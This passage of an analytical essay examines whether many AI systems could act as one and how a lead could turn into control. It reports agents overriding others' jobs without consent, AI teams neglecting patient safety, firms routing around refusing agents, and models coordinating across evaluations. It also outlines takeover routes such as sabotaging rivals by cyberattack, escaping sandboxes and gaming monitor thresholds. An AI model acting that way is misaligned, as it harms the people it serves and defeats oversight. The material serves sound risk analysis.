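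*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied milder conflicts, in which useful compromises were available. In one environment, 4 to 16 researchers each had an agent that ran jobs on a shared computing budget too small for all the jobs. The agents in a team ran the same model and could exchange messages. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% when one Opus 5 agent served everyone. Much of the problem was that agents did nothing. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. The GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other agents' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did.

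There is also some evidence of unity. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* mentions that instances of Claude Mythos 5 coordinated across evaluation runs. Nearly all the games and team experiments gave models their objectives through instructions, but if training gave a model a lasting objective of its own, every copy would have it. A million copies could then share a goal while appearing to serve a million different users, and tests with conflicting instructions might not reveal it. On present evidence, the president's copy and the legislature's copy would probably act as separate advisers, but nobody should rely on that without evidence about what objectives training has given them.

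### Orchestrators and automated firms

An orchestrator is an agent that divides a job among sub-agents. It sets their objectives, and their work fits into its plan, so the whole system is close to a single agent. But the system may not make the choices any one of its members would have made alone.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one coding agent with a team of a manager and eight coders, all running the same model. The task was to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less, but no software could meet both goals. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 patients at $4,000 each. Even if the software discharged everyone else at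 $500 each, the average would be $1,445.

The team gave much less weight to safety than the single agent did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team, and with Opus 4.7 it was 36 points lower. The gap was much smaller with weaker models, though on another task Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility. Coders kept to their own modules, were less likely to test the combined system, and often ignored or explained away the problems they found.

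Group chats and peer review didn't reliably help. The most effective change was to have the manager write a safety document and give one coder the authority to fix safety problems anywhere in the project. The team then behaved roughly as the single agent had, so the team's effective objectives depended on both the model and how the designers assigned responsibility.

An automated firm resembles a single agent more closely, because it has a lasting purpose and can replace its members. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a consultancy and a software team from AI agents. They based the ten consulting tasks on real US enforcement actions. In one task, the client wanted to raise a regional bank's profits, a goal that a real lender had pursued through discriminatory lending. Across the tasks, the organisations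 did better than single agents on business goals and worse on ethics. With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than organisations on a seven-point ethics scale, and 2.27 points higher after the researchers excluded outright refusals.

The consultancy also passed a version of the interference test. When some agents refused to take part, the others stopped emailing them and sent their work to agents that were still participating, and the organisation still produced the proposal. In a human firm, a few refusals might stop a project or bring it to a regulator's attention.

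*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) compares such collectives with human corporations. It draws on the philosophical idea of a group agent, which can have beliefs and motives different from those of its members. The law already treats a firm as a single entity that can be liable for what its employees do together. An automated firm built from five developers' models could therefore be more unified than a million copies of one model working for different people.

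### A market of rival agents

Agents in a market have different owners and conflicting aims. They can make binding deals, but a contract to deliver data doesn't commit either side to a common purpose. If an outsider removes one seller, its competitors will take its customers instead of trying to complete its plans. By all these measures a market isn't a single agent, although it can produce things that none of its members could produce alone.

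Rivals may not need much to act together, though. Paliskara and colleagues added a lead agent with no jobs of its own to the teams that shared a computing budget. When they told the lead to rank jobs by value, Claude teams serving four or eight users outperformed the single agent that served everyone. In another environment, four agents competed to get their users' code tested and merged before a deadline. Opus 5 teams achieved 81% of the best possible value, compared with 92% for a single coordinator. The teams' figure rose to 97% when every agent knew the release manager's priorities and the lead had announced which request to drop. Agents that knew the priorities did about as well without a lead.

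These agents accepted a common ranking even though some of their users lost out as a result. Real owners might not allow this, and competing companies may have no neutral manager to provide a ranking. But the results suggest that a market could become much more like a single agent without any change to the models in it.

### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggest that AGI may first appear as "patchwork AGI", a network of agents, none of which is general on its own. They think economics favours this because the most powerful model is too expensive for most jobs, and customers will choose cheaper specialists when these are good enough. Standard communication protocols let agents find out what other agents can do and pass work to them.

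In their example, a group of agents can produce a financial analysis that none of them can produce alone. Agent A takes the request and asks agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D runs code to find trends in those figures, and agent A combines the results into a summary.

Testing models one at a time would miss an ability that only the group has. Suppose a report needs four steps and each agent can do only one of them, with a 95% success rate. Every agent would fail a test that required the whole report, but together they would succeed about 81% of the time. Testing every possible team isn't practical either, because 100 kinds of agent can form nearly four million different teams of four, and larger teams or new ways of organising them would add more.

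There may also be no clear moment when a patchwork AGI arrives. Skills could build up slowly, or a better orchestrator could suddenly make existing agents much more capable together. Tomašev and colleagues would look for groups of agents that routinely solve problems their members can't solve alone, across enough cognitive domains to count as general. They suggest tracking the hardest tasks the best teams can do and how often new collaborations produce new kinds of ability. Another warning sign would be an "intelligence core", their term for a stable cluster of agents that exchange unusually large amounts of information.

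Tomašev and colleagues would still count a system that includes people as patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if its AI agents set the goals and hired humans only for narrow expert or physical tasks.

Part of their case is already out of date. They wrote that most models could handle only software tasks that take people less than three hours, a limit that GPT-6 has since passed at a 50% success rate. Single models are now broad enough that the first AGI may not be a patchwork of narrow specialists. But teams of agents can still do more than one agent can. Paliskara and colleagues mention that OpenAI used many agents working together for its result on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the best-known problems in mathematics. A network could also supply abilities that individual models lack, such as long-term memory.

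A patchwork AGI may or may not be a single agent. The group that writes the financial report has an orchestrator and a common task, so it acts as a single agent during that task. A market in which agents buy skills from each other could be just as capable without any overall goal. Tomašev and colleagues describe this second kind of AGI as a "state of affairs" rather than an entity.

### Safeguards for networks of agents

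Because training each agent to behave well may not make the network safe, Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of protection:

| Layer | Examples |
|---|---|
| Market design | Controlled access to the outside world, identities tied to legal owners, automatic halts when activity becomes dangerous |
| Baseline safety for each agent | Resistance to attacks, reliable shutdown, a separate sandbox |
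| Monitoring and oversight | Independent human overseers, tests of whole groups, searches for intelligence cores |
| Regulation | Legal liability, insurance, limits on how much computing power one group can hold |

They would also charge agents for harm they do to others. For example, an agent that filled a shared database with 95% redundant material would pay a high fee, because it would make everyone's searches slower and less accurate. Some monitoring thresholds would be secret, because agents might otherwise learn to stay just below them.

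Tomašev and colleagues think such a network could be easier to govern than a single AGI, because overseers can watch and regulate transactions between agents more easily than reasoning inside a model. The experiments with AI teams support their emphasis on testing agents in groups. But the market rules protect people only from agents that operate under them, and strict rules give developers a reason to go elsewhere. Safety checks also take time and money, so careful agents could lose business to careless ones unless customers pay extra for certified safety. Giving a network more ability to act in the outside world makes it more useful but also harder to contain.

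Some of the safeguards could even make the network more unified. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents put down a deposit that they lose if they misbehave, and that software release payments automatically once a job meets its terms. These tools give customers more reason to trust agents, but they also let rival agents make promises to each other that are hard to break. The central bodies that run the market create a similar danger. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the patchwork AGI itself, could capture this infrastructure and turn it against those it was meant to protect.

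## What changes if one system pulls far ahead

Market rules restrain AI agents only while someone can enforce them. A system much more capable than all the others, or a network that began acting as one agent, might break out of its sandbox and take control of the institutions that run the market. Many people who disagree about superintelligence disagree mainly about whether any system could get that far ahead.

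### Bostrom's case for a decisive lead

Bostrom argues that one project could pull far ahead if progress is fast enough. KatjaGrace (2014) summarises his reasoning in *Superintelligence 7*, written for a reading group on his book. In some historical technology races, the leading project was between a few months and a few years ahead of the next. If going from human-level AI to superintelligence takes decades, such a lead matters little, because several projects will be making the transition at the same time. If it takes weeks, the first project may finish before the second begins, which could give it a decisive strategic advantage.

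If progress keeps accelerating, a project that starts its takeoff slightly after the leader could still be far behind when the leader reaches superintelligence. Bostrom thinks spying on the leader might not help in time, because a rival could need months to change its approach. One commenter, Larks, doubted this, since a rival that had stolen the leader's code could run it. Another commenter replied that the rival might take a while to accept that its own approach had lost, and that the code might not suit its computers.

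The gap may narrow as ideas spread between projects, or if governments regulate the leader or seize its profits. Publishing research speeds up the spread of ideas. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, considers the near-term effects of openness mostly good for society, but the later strategic effects complex. But a lead may get easier to keep once it is large, and a project staffed by AI may have fewer problems with disloyalty.

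A leader might also choose not to use its advantage. The United States had the only nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not try to rule the world with them. One commenter thought it could have done so by bombing Soviet cities and quickly building more bombs. Another pointed out that the Soviet Union had just survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to be more willing than a human group to use a decisive advantage. Larks suggested this could be because a government facing even odds of global dominance or destruction would probably refuse the gamble, while an AI that cared only about the expected payoff might accept it. This reasoning applies only to an agent with very ambitious goals, not to a system that answers questions.

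The advantage also has to belong to a single agent. KatjaGrace points out that AI could be worth more than everything humans do and still give nobody a decisive advantage, because copies of the AI could work for different people. For example, a company might sell its system to thousands of organisations that each adapt it to their own goals, and no one would have taken over.

A guest contributor to the same post doubts that AI will give a small group such a lead. New technologies usually spread, because selling them pays better than hoarding them, and the rest of the world can do more research than any one team. A team with a budget of $1 billion would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete everyone else. Even then, it would produce the equivalent of $10 trillion, a modest share of world output. Another commenter thinks this requirement is too high, since a project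 might only need to overpower armies, or could steal what others produce. The contributor answers that governments would be more likely to confiscate a rich firm's assets than to let the firm rob them. That assumes governments notice in time, and the contributor agrees that a very fast, unexpected jump in ability could lead to a decisive advantage.

### One attempt or many

If one system can get a decisive lead, its developers may have only one chance to give it the right goals, because a system with dangerous goals and the ability to resist correction might never let them try again. They would therefore have to solve alignment for a kind of system nobody had yet observed. People rarely solve hard problems this way. The methods that make today's language models fairly well behaved came from years of trial and error on earlier models, and researchers in 2015 could hardly have designed them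 in advance.

With several systems of comparable power, a badly designed first system would be a setback that people could learn from. The other systems might also contain it, as police forces contain criminals without having to reform all of them. Whether they could would depend on how easy attack is relative to defence. If ten equally powerful systems each had an independent 20% chance of having dangerous goals, the chance that at least one was dangerous would be 89%. If one rogue system could defeat the rest, having ten systems would be much worse than having one. If the rogue systems needed a majority to win, the chance of disaster would fall to 0.6%. But systems trained in the same way may share the same flaw, and then having ten would offer little protection.

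A decisive lead also raises the value of winning a race. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* asserts that superintelligence will give its holder a decisive economic and military advantage, and that the free world's survival is therefore at stake. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* replies that this kind of argument has several hidden premises, including that AI could give a modern superpower a decisive strategic advantage. If it couldn't, a country that finished six months late might lose some sales and influence, but it would still be able to defend itself.

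Even if the winner takes everything, hurrying may not be worthwhile. Suppose a laboratory has a 50% chance of winning and a 60% chance of aligning its system if it wins. If hurrying raises its chance of winning to 70% but lowers its chance of alignment to 40%, its chance of winning with an aligned system falls from 30% to 28%. If the chance of alignment drops only to 50%, that combined chance rises to 35%. The case for caution is stronger if the laboratory would accept a rival's victory, because a careful rival might also align its system.

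### How much a head start is worth

The value of a head start depends on how fast both sides are improving. If two developers' systems both double in ability every T months and the leader is L months ahead, the leader's system has 2^(L/T) times the ability of the follower's. "Ability" here means something like the amount of useful work a system can do, not its test score.

| Doubling time | One-month lead | Three-month lead | One-year lead |
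|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 1.06 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Three months | 1.3 | 2 | 16 |
| One month | 2 | 8 | 4,096 |
| One week | About 20 | About 8,000 | Over 4 quadrillion |

A three-month lead might mean a slightly better product or a system thousands of times more capable, depending on the doubling time. The last figure in the table is absurd, because no real process could double every week for a year. But a few months of very fast growth might be enough to put one system far ahead.

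The table also shows how demanding the 10,000-fold requirement is. Becoming 10,000 times more capable takes a little over 13 doublings, so a project with a three-month lead over the rest of the world would have to double its ability every seven days to get there before anyone started to catch up. With a one-year lead, it would have to double every four weeks.

Doubling every week would be much faster than anything developers do today. Training a successor to a leading model commonly takes three to six months, so a three-month lead might not cover even one generation. Older accounts of an intelligence explosion assumed that an AI would think about as fast as a chip performs simple operations, so it could improve itself within hours or even seconds. Language models are far slower because each step of their reasoning takes an enormous number of those operations. Building more chips and power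 plants also takes months or years. However, developers can change the software around a model without retraining it, and a system that learned new skills while it worked could improve faster than developers can train successors.

### When a lead grows and when it shrinks

Steady doubling is only one possibility. If AI systems do the research that improves them, their rate of progress may depend on how capable they already are. A simple way to write this is

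dA/dt = c × A^p

where A is ability, t is time, c is a constant, and p measures how strongly present ability speeds up further progress. At p = 1, a system that is twice as capable improves twice as fast, which gives steady doubling. Below 1, each gain in ability speeds up research by less than the same proportion. Above 1, it speeds up research by more.

In the next table, both systems start with an ability of 1, c is 2 per year, and the follower starts three months after the leader. The figures show how many times more capable the leader is.

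| Time since the leader started | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 5 months | 1.47 | 1.65 | 4 |
| 5.9 months | 1.44 | 1.65 | 31 |

When p is 0.5, the leader's ability after t years is (1 + t)². Its absolute lead keeps growing, but the ratio between the two systems' abilities shrinks towards 1 and is only 1.05 after ten years. When p is 1, the ratio never changes.

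When p is 2, the leader's ability is 1/(1 − 2t), which becomes infinite after six months. The follower's ability is only 2 at that point, so the ratio between them grows without limit. Real ability can't become infinite, because chips, energy or what there is to discover would limit it. If both systems eventually reached the same limit, the follower would catch up. A leader with this kind of growth therefore has a temporary advantage, and has to use it to stop its rivals before they reach the limit too.

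Nobody has measured p for AI systems that improve themselves. There is some evidence of diminishing returns. Developers have to multiply training compute to get each further modest reduction in a model's prediction errors, and algorithms seem to have improved at a fairly steady percentage each year even though the field grew quickly. But Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its general index rose almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the previous two. AI may be starting to speed up its own development, but a new method could explain the change equally well, because it came at about the same time as reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning. Points on an index are also not units of ability, so we can't infer p from a straight line on the index.

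### Using the lead before rivals catch up

A system that was far ahead would still have to turn its ability into control within the time available. Some routes would be too slow. Winning elections takes years, and so would earning enough money to buy most of the world's chips or hire away every rival's staff. A biological attack might take weeks or months to prepare.

A cyberattack on the other developers is probably the fastest option. The leader could delete its rivals' models, or secretly introduce small errors into their code to make their next models worse. The attack's success would depend largely on how well the rivals had protected their computers and whether their AI systems could find the damage.

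A small force can sometimes defeat a much larger one. Commenters on KatjaGrace's post discussed Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro, who each arrived in the Americas with a few hundred men and conquered an empire. Others objected that disease had weakened the empires and that many local rebels had joined the Spanish. One reply was that an AI could also find allies, such as by advising one side in a war between humans. The conquests are therefore better evidence that a small group can win than that better technology is enough by itself.

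A leader that failed to win quickly might still grow faster than its rivals, because a larger system has more resources to invest. Large human organisations usually lose some of this advantage as their members pursue their own interests. AI copies with the same goals might avoid this problem, though the turf wars between Claude agents show that present systems do not always avoid it.

The rivals could respond by forming a coalition, as European states did against their strongest neighbours in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. If the leader is twice as capable as each of three rivals, it can beat any one of them but may lose to all three together. If it is 8,000 times as capable, a coalition of three would make almost no difference. Abilities also don't always add up. Three weak chess players who discuss their moves still won't play like a grandmaster, and three mediocre security systems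 may all miss the same attack.

To win, one system would probably need a lead that is long compared with its doubling time, returns to self-improvement that don't diminish too quickly, and a way to defeat its rivals before they catch up or unite. Meeting all three conditions would be hard, so an outcome with several powerful systems seems more likely. But this forecast relies heavily on how AI companies work today, and a new method of self-improvement could make it wrong.

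### The gap between developers in late 2026

Public models show little sign of one system pulling far ahead. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 37 benchmarks into one scale, on which GPT-5 scores 150. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol. By November, according to Hong, the same companies' newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, held the top two places.

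The best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, so the earlier two-point gap between OpenAI and Anthropic amounted to a lead of about seven weeks. A lead that long would make the leader 1.1 times as capable if ability were doubling every year, and more than 100 times as capable if it were doubling every week.

Other developers are further behind, but only by months. According to Epoch AI, the best models with downloadable weights have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or eight points on the index, since January 2026. The order of developers also changes. Between 2024 and early 2026, Google DeepMind ranged from slightly ahead of the industry's trend to about seven months behind it.

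These small differences are uncertain. Epoch AI's range for Gemini 3 Pro, for example, was nearly seven points wide, more than three times the gap between GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1. Epoch AI also warns that developers can train their models to do well on particular benchmarks. There is some evidence that developers of downloadable models do this more, in which case the true gap between open and closed models is larger than it looks.

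Which system leads also depends on what the test measures. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra a record 170 on mathematics, but on software engineering it scored 164, behind Fable 5.1 at 167. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Fable 5.1 first on its own index, followed by GPT-6 Astra. In November, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks in areas such as chip design, biology and finance, but described it as bad at software engineering. A lead in software engineering may matter more for strategy than the same lead in law or finance, because it could help a developer build its next model sooner.

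All these figures describe models that outsiders can test. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates and reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. The sources say these models have been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests, although the models do not yet far surpass humans in virtually every field.

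The real gap between Anthropic and OpenAI could be larger or smaller than the public scores suggest. If both are holding back similar models, they may be close to each other but much further ahead of everyone else, including the governments that are supposed to check them and the companies that have to defend ordinary computers. Some people at the AI companies want to keep future frontier models for internal use only, which would make the gap even harder to see. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

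### A world prepared for unaligned agents

Drexler responds to the fear that one system could pull far ahead by proposing a prepared world, where people have used AI services to build strong defences before anyone builds a dangerous agent. His plan doesn't require people to solve alignment for powerful agents first, because each of the services that design and run the defences would have a limited task.

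When it was unclear whether a kind of weapon would work, the simulations used to test the defences would assume that it did. They would also give the defenders far more resources than the attackers. Once the defences were in place, the security services would use surveillance to estimate the most that an untrusted actor could physically do, and would keep enough resources ready to stop the worst case. Drexler expects that crude versions would need harsh restrictions on what people may own or do, and that better designs would need milder ones.

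Drexler contrasts this with present-day security, which often depends on weapons that can also be used to attack. When one country arms to protect itself, its neighbours feel threatened and do the same. Purely defensive systems could avoid this problem. He also sees serious difficulties in the common alternative of letting an aligned superintelligence take control of the world. People would disagree about which values it should have and would not trust it to carry them out, and powerful countries might attack before it was ready.

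His plan relies on the defenders having plenty of time or far more resources than the attacker. If resources can make up for skill, defenders with 1,000 times an attacker's resources can hold out until the attacker is 1,000 times more capable, which takes about ten doublings. Against an attacker three months ahead, the defences would hold if capability took more than nine days to double. But resources may not fully make up for skill. A more capable system could invent an attack that the defenders' AI might never think of, and extra guards would not help against it.

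Drexler expects any one AI system to exist alongside many others whose combined abilities exceed its own, partly because developers can train and run the same software many times. If he is right, no single attacker would be far ahead. But he also accepts that automated AI research could give one organisation such a lead. In that case, either the defences would have to be ready beforehand or the leader would have to help build them.

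A security service that can watch everyone and stop any threat has much of the power that Bostrom attributes to a singleton, and a small group that captured it could use it to seize control. Drexler wants the service to be impartial but leaves open how to guarantee that. Physical security would also do little to prevent a gradual loss of control in which nobody uses force.

Strong defences have another drawback for people who hope a well-aligned system will come first. Defences that stop a dangerous leading system from disabling its competitors would also prevent a well-aligned one from disabling dangerous rivals. Several powerful systems would then remain, and people would have to keep all of them under control for as long as they existed.

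### Sabotage as a deterrent

A government that couldn't rely on defence might try to stop a rival from getting a decisive lead. Advocates of a strategy called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction compare it to nuclear deterrence. If one country aggressively tried to dominate through AI, others would sabotage the project, using anything from secret cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They claim the major powers are already in this position, because sabotaging an AI project is relatively easy. A government that knew its project would probably fail might not try.

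A commenter on KatjaGrace's post suggested Operation Opera, in which Israeli aircraft destroyed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, as a precedent for sabotaging an AI project. Sabotage could be useful even if it only delayed the project. At a doubling time of one week, cutting a three-month lead to one month would reduce the leader's advantage from about 8,000-fold to about 20-fold.

But the same fast growth would make deterrence difficult. Governments would have only weeks to discover the project, agree that it was a bid for dominance and act. Bostrom notes that large projects are easy to monitor, but a small one designed to be secret from the start could be hard to find. Governments could see a large data centre from space without being able to tell that it was running a better training algorithm. The leader might also keep copies of its model elsewhere, so a strike would slow its research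 without removing the system it had already built.

Deterrence also requires both sides to understand what would provoke an attack. Companies train powerful models for ordinary commercial reasons, and a government might mistake a new product for an attempt to take over. If it bombed a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons, it could start the war it was trying to prevent. Secret cyberattacks carry less risk of escalation, but they are less useful as a warning if the victim thinks its training run failed by accident.

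The strategy works best against a single project with a known owner and a few large data centres. It would be much harder to use against a network of AI agents spread across many companies and countries, because there might be no leader to threaten and an attack would also damage the attacker's own economy.

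## How many separate systems could bring about the same loss of control

Even if several firms and governments have comparable AI, people could lose control in two ways. The systems might join forces against people, or people might lose control although no system ever tried to take it. A network of AI agents with no leader to threaten is also hard to sabotage. Sabotage may seem unnecessary because each firm or government can use its AI to keep the others in check, so people may hope to stay in charge.

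### An army of ordinary ability

Karnofsky, who had earlier proposed that AGI could remain a tool, made the case for the first danger in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022). His argument requires only AI systems that can do roughly what a person working remotely from a computer can do, not superhuman ability. He asks what would happen if, for some reason, such systems coordinated to overthrow humanity.

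His answer depends on how many there would be. Training a model takes far more computing than running it, so the hardware that trained it can run a great many copies. Karnofsky takes his figures from a report by Cotra. He assumes that training takes 10^30 FLOP, or basic arithmetic operations, and that one copy needs 10^14 FLOP per second to run. This gives

10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 317 million years.

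The developer could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year each. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware and look for cheaper ways to run themselves, which might bring their number into the billions. Karnofsky compares them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet.

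### What has changed since the estimate

Known training runs have been much smaller than Karnofsky assumed. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimates took more than 10^26 FLOP to train. By Karnofsky's formula, that much computing would run only about 32,000 copies for a year.

Karnofsky's estimate of the computing power needed to run an AI, 100 trillion FLOP per second, has held up better. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 needs 100 to 600 billion FLOP for each token (a short piece of text) and uses 100,000 to a million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour. These figures imply that matching one person's pace takes between 3 trillion and 170 trillion FLOP per second, a range that includes Karnofsky's estimate.

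But Karnofsky counted only as much computing as one training run uses, and companies now use far more than that to run models. By late 2025, OpenAI had enough hardware for about 10^25 FLOP a day, so every ten days it could do as much computing as it took to train Grok-3. Epoch AI estimated that this hardware could support about 7 million digital workers, with a 90% range from 400,000 to 300 million. The estimate covers only tasks AI could already do.

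More recent figures are close to Karnofsky's. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, use the supply of high-bandwidth memory, a scarce component of AI chips, to calculate how many agents the industry could run. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on the most capable models. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper bound of nearly 2 billion with cheap models. Slow construction of data centres could delay agents on this scale. But Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the capacity to run agents had grown much faster than raw computing power, which grew 2.6-fold.

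Unlike Karnofsky's agents, these can't yet replace a remote worker, because they are still weak at long projects. They also have many owners. His 300 million copies all ran on one developer's hardware, while the new estimate covers chips across the whole industry. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. So a population as large as Karnofsky's is becoming realistic, but it is less obvious that the agents would be on the same side.

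### Whether rivals' systems would join forces

Karnofsky considers the objection that a balance of power would protect people. He replies that it wouldn't help if AIs collectively had different goals from humans and were willing to coordinate, because only each side's total numbers and resources would then matter. His reply is right, but it depends mostly on those two conditions.

Suppose AI systems hold 80% of the world's capacity to fight and produce, and people hold 20%. If every system joined an uprising, the rebels would outmatch people four to one. If half joined and the other half defended their owners, the rebels would be outmatched 60 to 40, and they would need more than 62.5% of all systems to hold a majority. But if the systems that didn't join stood aside, the rebels would need only a little over 25%. A balance of power therefore requires AIs that actively defend people.

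Systems from rival firms might share a goal because developers use similar methods and data and so make similar mistakes. They might also act alike without communicating. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents chose between two resources, A and B. A group could complete eight jobs only if at least six agents chose A and at least two chose B. When researchers showed all nine agents the same number, every agent chose A in 17 of 24 groups running one model, and each of those groups completed six jobs. In the other seven groups, nearly every agent avoided A, and the groups completed two to four jobs. When the agents in each group saw different numbers, the overall share choosing A hardly changed, but nine groups completed all eight jobs.

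Here, acting alike made the agents worse at their task, because they needed to divide the work. An uprising would also require dividing the work, but some harmful acts wouldn't. If a piece of news led every copy of a model to stop work or disable its monitoring, the copies would not need to plan together. Karnofsky notes that human revolutions can also begin quickly, once people see that enough others might join in.

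Secrecy would be harder for the AIs. If 33 million agents were waiting for an opportunity and each independently had a one-in-a-million chance of giving the plan away, it would almost certainly leak. But copies of one model aren't independent, so if one would keep the secret, perhaps all would. People might also dismiss a warning. Karnofsky expects scattered incidents of AI misconduct before a revolt, and doubts that these would make the world stop using AI.

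### How institutions could stop responding to people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe the second danger in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that people could permanently lose control without a revolt, even if each AI system did what its operators asked. In their view, economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well because people steer them on purpose, for instance by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because they need people to do the work. If AI did the work instead, that need would disappear and people would have less power to steer, since a strike, for example, is no threat if nobody needs the strikers' labor.

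About 60% of US national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Businesses make what people want because people can pay for it, and most people get their money from work. Once AI is cheaper and better than human workers, companies that keep their human staff will lose business to companies that replace them. People may also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which makes them easier to replace.

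The loss could be hard to notice while incomes are rising. Suppose the economy grows tenfold while labour's share of income falls from 60% to 10%. Total wages would still rise by two-thirds. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It could become absolute if AI businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, making even basic goods unaffordable in a very rich world.

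Culture has also always depended on people to carry it, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems could keep such an ideology going without human believers. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example of a pattern spreading through machines. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody persona called Sydney. News stories about it entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies.

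Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. States funded by oil revenue often depend less on their citizens and listen to them less, and a state funded by taxes on AI companies might do the same. Automated police and armies would make coups easier and could also let a government ignore the threat of revolution. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI to draft laws that few people could understand.

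These systems may correct each other, with governments regulating companies and voters replacing governments. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between them can also work against people, as when tobacco companies used their wealth to shape policy and public attitudes. Fixing a problem in one system can also create a weakness in another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, for example, people can buy food again, but they now depend on the government for that income.

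None of this requires the AI systems to form a single agent or to want power. Kulveit and colleagues say the loss of control needn't involve agentic action by AIs at all, because people and institutions would hand over control by following their own incentives. It does depend heavily on how many kinds of work AI can do. When earlier machines replaced people at particular tasks, the workers moved to others. If AI could do almost every job, they would have few other jobs to move to.

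### Production webs and selection

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch tells several stories in which humanity dies out because of AI, but no single person or machine is the cause. A robust agent-agnostic process is "not particularly sensitive to which agents carry out which parts". An arms race is an example, since a general who refuses to take part will probably be replaced by one who agrees.

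In the best known of these stories, companies automate their management and then everything else. Fully automated companies make decisions and close deals faster, so they prefer to trade with each other. In time they form a "production web" that has its own materials, factories and power and needs nothing from outside. With no human workers or customers, these companies have no commercial reason to protect people, and they may use resources or pollute in ways that people can't survive. In a later statement that Kulveit and colleagues quote, Critch put the chance of extinction through a gradual loss of control at 50%, most of it from a process that would begin in the 2030s. This is his personal judgement, and few of the steps towards extinction have anything close to a measured probability.

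A company whose AI faithfully serves its shareholders could also automate, join the web and produce just as efficiently. Its shareholders don't want to die, so the story leaves unclear why the company would use its resources in a way that kills them.

One answer is that each company may harm other companies' shareholders. In a simple example, there are 100 automated companies, each with its own group of owners. Each can adopt a process that earns its owners $10 billion but does $30 billion of damage, spread evenly over all the groups. The owners bear only $0.3 billion of the damage from their own company, so an AI that served them perfectly would adopt the process. If all 100 companies do this, every group gains $10 billion and loses $30 billion. But governments have dealt with many problems like this through taxes and bans, and the AI systems might negotiate a binding agreement. The web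 becomes deadly only if those remedies also fail, so Critch's story depends on something like the account of weakened governments.

Competition could also change which AI systems exist. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that evolutionary pressure generally favours selfish species, and that future AIs will probably be selfish too. Systems that put all their effort into growth would gradually outnumber those that put some of it into people, even if nearly all were well behaved at first.

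How fast this happens depends on growth rates. Suppose well-behaved companies start with 99% of an industry and grow by 15% a year, while the rest ignore human interests and grow by 20%. The second group would take 108 years to catch up, which gives governments plenty of time. If both growth rates were ten times higher, it would take only 25 years. A tax that cost the second group slightly more than its advantage would make its share shrink instead. People also choose which models to copy, so the process may be more like breeding dogs than like natural selection. But breeders select for traits they can see, and a company can see which model makes more money much more easily than which one would protect its customers when nobody is checking.

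### Three reasons for hope

Institutions may adapt, as they did to industrialisation. Pensioners do little paid work but have considerable political power because they vote. Norway has large oil revenues and is still a democracy. These cases count against the idea that governments listen only to people whose labour they need. However, Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and its government still needs workers, soldiers and taxpayers. There has not yet been a country where nearly everyone does as little paid work as pensioners do.

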